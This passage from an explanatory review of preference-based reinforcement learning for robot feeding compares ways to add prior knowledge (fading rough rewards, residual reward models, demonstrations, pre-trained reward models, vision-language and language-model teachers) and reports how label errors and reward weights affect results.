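to watch every pair one clip after the other, or about 14 working weeks. Showing the two clips side by side would halve that, but someone who judged the robot by being fed would have to accept 100,000 spoonfuls.

This is an unusually large amount of feedback relative to the robot's experience. The runs based on PEBBLE lasted 8 million steps, or 40,000 episodes at the default length. The teacher would see each episode two and a half times on average, whereas the teachers in Christiano and colleagues' experiments saw less than 1% of what their agents did. More labels on the same experience might therefore have helped little.

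Feeding is nevertheless the easiest of the simulator's six tasks. When Erickson and colleagues trained robots on the full reward to help a person who held still, the best success rate was 88% for feeding, but only 26% for dressing and 8% for lifting an arm back onto a bed. On those last two tasks, the learning algorithm failed to find good behaviour even with the full reward.

### A rough reward that fades away

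Liu and Chen's rough reward is minus the distance $d$ from the spoon to the mouth. At step $t$ of a run of $T$ steps, the robot learns from

$$r_{\text{train}} = \lambda_t\,(-d) + \hat r_{\text{mean}}, \qquad \lambda_t = \lambda_0\,\frac{T-t}{T}$$

Here $\hat r_{\text{mean}}$ is the average of three reward models trained on the teacher's choices. The weight $\lambda_t$ starts at $\lambda_0$ and falls steadily to zero, so by the end only the learned reward counts. The program picks queries by disagreement among the three models. The rest of the loop is the same as in the base algorithm, which was PrefPPO in one set of experiments ($\lambda_0 = 1$) and PEBBLE in the other ($\lambda_0 = 15$).

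A weight of 15 is large. If Liu and Chen kept PEBBLE's limits of −1 and 1 on the learned reward and measured distance in metres, the rough reward at first exceeds the largest possible learned reward whenever the spoon is more than 7 cm from the mouth. The learned reward can outweigh the rough reward only within that distance, where most of the person's preferences matter. Halfway through training, the distance has grown to 13 cm.

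The weight has to fade because the rough reward can conflict with the person's preferences. Suppose two robots start 60 cm from the mouth and move at constant speed, one reaching it in 20 steps and the other in 100. Their distances from the mouth, summed over all steps, are about 6 m and 30 m, so at a weight of 15 the faster robot scores 360 points more than the slower one. Someone who wants to be fed slowly would prefer the slower one.

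Potential-based shaping avoids this conflict because it only shifts reward between steps on the robot's path, which leaves the best policy unchanged. It rewards the robot for progress, $d - \gamma d'$, where $d'$ is the distance after the step. Without the discount, both robots then receive 0.6 in total, however long they take. Liu and Chen call their method reward shaping, but they add the distance itself, so they need the fading weight to remove the bias.

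### Results and sensitivity to the weight

With either base algorithm, the combined reward worked almost as well as the true reward and much better than preferences alone. The rough reward alone was of little use, understandably, since the distance to the mouth is the same whether the spoon is full or empty.

Each curve averages only three runs. Liu and Chen also tried several initial weights for their own method, while PrefPPO and PEBBLE have no such setting to tune. All the comparisons used 50,000 queries, so they don't show how many labels the rough reward would save. They don't test personalisation either, because every run used the same hidden preferences.

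The combined method also did well with the flawed teachers from *B-Pref*, but the "noisy" teacher (the same as Stoc) was a weak test. It errs mainly on close pairs, and in this task an average difference of just 0.05 per step adds up to a gap of 10, at which it almost never errs. The teacher that reverses 10% of its answers was a harder test.

Liu and Chen also varied how the weight fades.

| Schedule | Time for the weight to halve |
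|---|---|
| Exponential, fast | 69,000 steps |
| Exponential, slow | 693,000 steps |
| Linear | 4 million steps with PEBBLE, 8 million with PrefPPO |

They concluded that the rough reward should act over a long period, which favours the two slower schedules, and that the initial weight still needs careful tuning. They used the true return to guide their choice of weight, but a designer would have to choose one without it.

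### Exploration or information

Liu and Chen present the rough reward as a guide to exploration. If they are right, the gain shows that poor exploration was limiting learning. But the rough reward also gives the robot information about the goal. Distance from the mouth is one of the terms in the hidden reward, so the robot no longer has to infer that term from thousands of choices. This could help even an agent that already explored well.

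The need for a slow schedule is some evidence that information matters. If the robot only had to find the mouth, the guide could stop once the replay buffer held enough successful approaches. But the reward model may simply need many labels before it can take over, and those labels arrive gradually.

An experiment could separate the two causes by having one agent collect the experience and another learn from it. PEBBLE allows this because it learns from stored experience.

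| Agent that collects the experience and clips | Learner uses the learned reward only | Learner also uses the rough reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the learned reward only | PEBBLE | Information without guidance |
| Also follows the rough reward | Guidance without information | Liu and Chen's method |

If guidance alone closed most of the gap, exploration would be the main bottleneck. If information alone did so, the labels were providing too little information about the goal. In every case the learner would need some experience of its own, because learning entirely from another agent's behaviour causes errors. Counting the clips in which food reaches the mouth would also help. Liu and Chen report neither test.

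Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, come closer to separating the causes. They keep the prior reward $r^0$ at full weight throughout training and learn a correction to it:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'_\psi\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

The program scales the prior to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correction lies between −1 and 1, so it can reverse the sign of the prior only where the prior is within one standard deviation of its average. The correction network also receives the prior's value as an input.

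One test used a reversed prior, which rewarded the robot for being far from the goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning on this prior failed, but the full method still reached 100% success. The reversed prior contains the same distance information as the correct one but pushes the robot the wrong way, so the method apparently did not need helpful guidance. But random priors also did little harm, which suggests the task could be learned without any prior. The test used standard robot-arm tasks on which PEBBLE already makes progress, so the result may not hold where the robot has trouble finding the object.

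Their pick-and-reach task looks more like an exploration problem. The robot had to grasp a block and carry it to a target. The prior was only the negative of the distance between hand and block, so the robot had to learn the target's position from the labels. After 800,000 steps of simulated training, policies trained with this prior succeeded on a real arm 95% of the time, compared with 0% for PEBBLE. At pushing a block, which requires no grasp, the rates were 95% and 90%. The prior probably helped mainly by bringing the hand to the block. But the hidden reward included the same distance, so this test doesn't fully separate the causes either.

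The correction also needed fewer labels. On the button task, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% when the teacher answered five queries per session instead of 50, while the method stayed above 85% whether a person or GPT-5 wrote the prior. Five volunteers then gave 400 labels for a window-opening task, and the method again learned faster than PEBBLE. But the labelling screen showed each clip's total reward as a reference, so the volunteers' answers may not have been fully independent of the benchmark.

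### What different kinds of prior knowledge assume

A rough reward is one of several ways to give the robot a head start. All of them let someone other than the current user influence what the robot learns.

| Prior knowledge | What has to exist beforehand | Whose judgement it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Rough task reward | A known goal and a way to measure progress | The designer's |
| Demonstrations | Someone who can perform the task with the robot | The demonstrator's, including accidental habits |
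| Pre-trained reward model | Labels or recordings from related tasks | That of earlier teachers and demonstrators |
| Vision-language model as teacher | A task description, and images that show which behaviour is better | That of whoever wrote the description, plus the model's learned tendencies |

### Demonstrations

Researchers have combined demonstrations with preferences in deep reinforcement learning since at least 2018, when *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* appeared. Demonstrations help with exploration because they contain behaviour that the agent would otherwise have to find by chance. They can also supply a reward, if the program learns to reward behaviour that resembles them.

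Cao and colleagues learned such a reward from 50 demonstrations. When they used preferences to retrain the same network, success on the button task stalled at 20%. When they left the imitation reward unchanged and learned a separate correction, success reached 100%. They attribute the difference to the sudden change in training objective, which can destroy what the network learned from the demonstrations.

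The imitation reward was still the weakest of their three priors on most robot-arm tasks. The next table shows success on the button task when some labels were wrong. The base method was PEBBLE for the random choices and MRN for the reversed labels.

| Prior | Random choices on close pairs | 10% reversed | 15% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 16% | 2% |
| Hand-written distance | 99% | 99% | 46% |
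| Written by GPT-5 | 95% | 91% | 49% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 87% | 47% | 29% |

Demonstrations cover only a narrow range of states, so a reward learned from them is unreliable elsewhere. Demonstrations worked best when the robot had to learn from camera images, probably because the policy could reuse the image-processing network trained on them.

To teach a feeding robot by demonstration, someone would have to steer its arm smoothly to another person's mouth dozens of times. A caregiver might manage this, but the demonstrations would then show how the caregiver likes to feed people.

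### Reward models trained on other tasks

*UBP2* describes earlier work that trains a reward model on similar tasks and then adapts it to the new one with a few preferences. Ghosh and colleagues instead reuse a vision-language embedding, a pair of networks that turn an image and a sentence into lists of numbers. The two lists should be similar if the sentence describes the image. Comparing each frame of a clip with "open the door" gives a crude reward, and comparing the total rewards of two clips gives a preference label without human feedback.

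These labels alone were too unreliable to teach the tasks. The method therefore filters them much as RIME does and sends some of the uncertain pairs to a better teacher. The better labels train the reward model and a small set of added layers that adapt the embedding. Another training task, predicting which action led from one image to the next, stops the embedding from becoming outdated as the policy improves.

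On most tasks the method matched PEBBLE with half as many answers from the better teacher, and for opening a drawer it needed 80% fewer. Starting from an embedding already adapted to a related task saved more, at least 75% in every case, and in the best case it matched PEBBLE with 2,500 answers instead of 25,000. But the tasks in each pair were closely related (opening a door and then a drawer, or closing a window and then opening it), and someone must already have labelled the first task.

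*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) pre-trains a reward model on a much larger scale, using more than a million recordings from 21 robot platforms and from people. The model predicts progress in every frame and which of two recordings shows the task done better. The comparisons need no new human labels because a program builds them from existing recordings, pairing a success with a failure, the right task with a different one, or a normal video with one that partly runs backwards. Tests on unfamiliar scenes measured the rank correlation between the model's scores and the true order of failed, partial and successful attempts. It was 0.31 when the model learned progress alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 when failed attempts were also added.

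On a real robot arm, this reward improved a general-purpose policy from 20% to 85% success in about 40 minutes. Nobody labelled anything, though a person had to reset the scene. Exploration was much easier than it would have been for an untrained policy, because this one already succeeded some of the time.

The main alternative to Robometer in that test came from *RoboReward* (2026), which also compared 22 vision-language models at rating robot behaviour from 1 to 5. The paper's largest model had an average error of 0.67 points, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A low average error does not guarantee a useful reward. In the robot test, a smaller version of the RoboReward model reported success 51 times and was wrong 45 times, often because the robot had picked up the wrong object. The policy trained on it reached only 55%. Robometer reported success 18 times and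 was right every time.

Neither model would have information about how a particular person likes to eat. In Robometer's training data, progress in a successful recording is the fraction of the recording that has passed, so it rises from 0 to 1 whether the attempt is gentle or hasty.

### Vision-language models as teachers

A vision-language model can also answer the queries in place of the teacher, but its answers still take time. Ghosh and colleagues report five seconds per query for Gemini 1.5 Pro. At that rate, a budget of 20,000 queries takes about 28 hours.

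The error rate depends heavily on the task and the model. Li, Kethireddy and Das measured it for three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, an open model from 2025, in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

| Parameters | Wrong labels, balancing a pole | Wrong labels, moving a football into a goal |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 45.8% | 46.3% |
| 32 billion | 7.0% | 35.6% |
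| 72 billion | 0.8% | 29.6% |

The largest model could easily identify which pole was more upright, but the football task requires judging depth, and the goal sometimes hid the ball. No policy trained on these labels learned to score. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) found a similar error rate of 20% to 30% with its own teacher. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures probably overstate a current teacher's error rate.

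The harm from the teacher's errors depends on which image pairs it gets wrong. With the smallest model as teacher, the pole-balancing agent earned −201, while an agent trained with the same share of random errors earned −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of similar images, where a wrong answer matters less. The larger models did not show this advantage, but each of those results comes from a single run.

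*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also suggests that ambiguous pairs may be a bigger problem than wrong labels, because a training loss that tolerates wrong labels helped only slightly. Dropping the pairs that the vision-language model labeled as ties consistently improved results in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling*.

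Filters designed for random errors may not protect against errors that follow a pattern. Li and colleagues tested RIME on the running cheetah with 30% of labels wrong. Its return was 473 when the errors were random and 182 when they fell on the pairs that the reward model scored as closest. RIME's filter depends on confident predictions, and the reward model makes no confident predictions on those pairs.

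Potential-based shaping is another way to limit the damage from wrong labels. With it, wrong labels can in theory slow learning but can't change which policy is best. This protection requires a correct task reward, which preference-based learning usually lacks. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses the model's labels to shape a sparse task reward. In a test on opening a door, more accurate labels led to faster learning. When more than half the labels were wrong, the agent tended to start out worse than one with no shaping.

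### Telling the robot in words

Images show little of what matters most in feeding, such as the pressure of a spoon on the lips. *PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) instead gives a language model, GPT-4o, access to the robot's states and actions and asks it ten times to write a program that scores a whole trajectory. The programs differ in what they measure and how they weight it, and their scores are combined to decide each comparison between trajectories.

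When PrefCLM combines the programs' scores, it accounts for how strongly each program favors one trajectory. Suppose one program gives the first trajectory 70% of its score, and two others give it 45%. A majority vote would pick the second trajectory. PrefCLM turns each split into degrees of belief, reserving some for "undecided", and multiplies the beliefs together. The first trajectory gets a belief of 0.57 and the second 0.40, so the one strong preference outweighs the two weak ones. In simulation, this method worked better than majority voting.

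Ten people then tried a real feeding arm. Each described how they wanted to be fed, watched the robot at three points during training, and commented each time, for example that its path to the mouth was too direct. After each comment, the language model rewrote the scoring programs and the system relabelled the stored comparisons. Participants rated each policy without knowing which one it was. They were more satisfied with PrefCLM than with either a version that relied on a single scoring program or the policy before any personal adjustment.

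Each participant gave four statements instead of making what could have been thousands of choices between clips. The participants were university students and staff with an average age of 24.5, not people who need help with eating. No group taught the robot by comparing clips, so the study can't show whether the scoring programs captured the participants' wishes as well as their own choices would have. For safety, the researchers had first trained the robot in simulation on Assistive Gym's full reward, so it never had to learn to find the mouth from preferences. The participants' comments only changed how it fed them.
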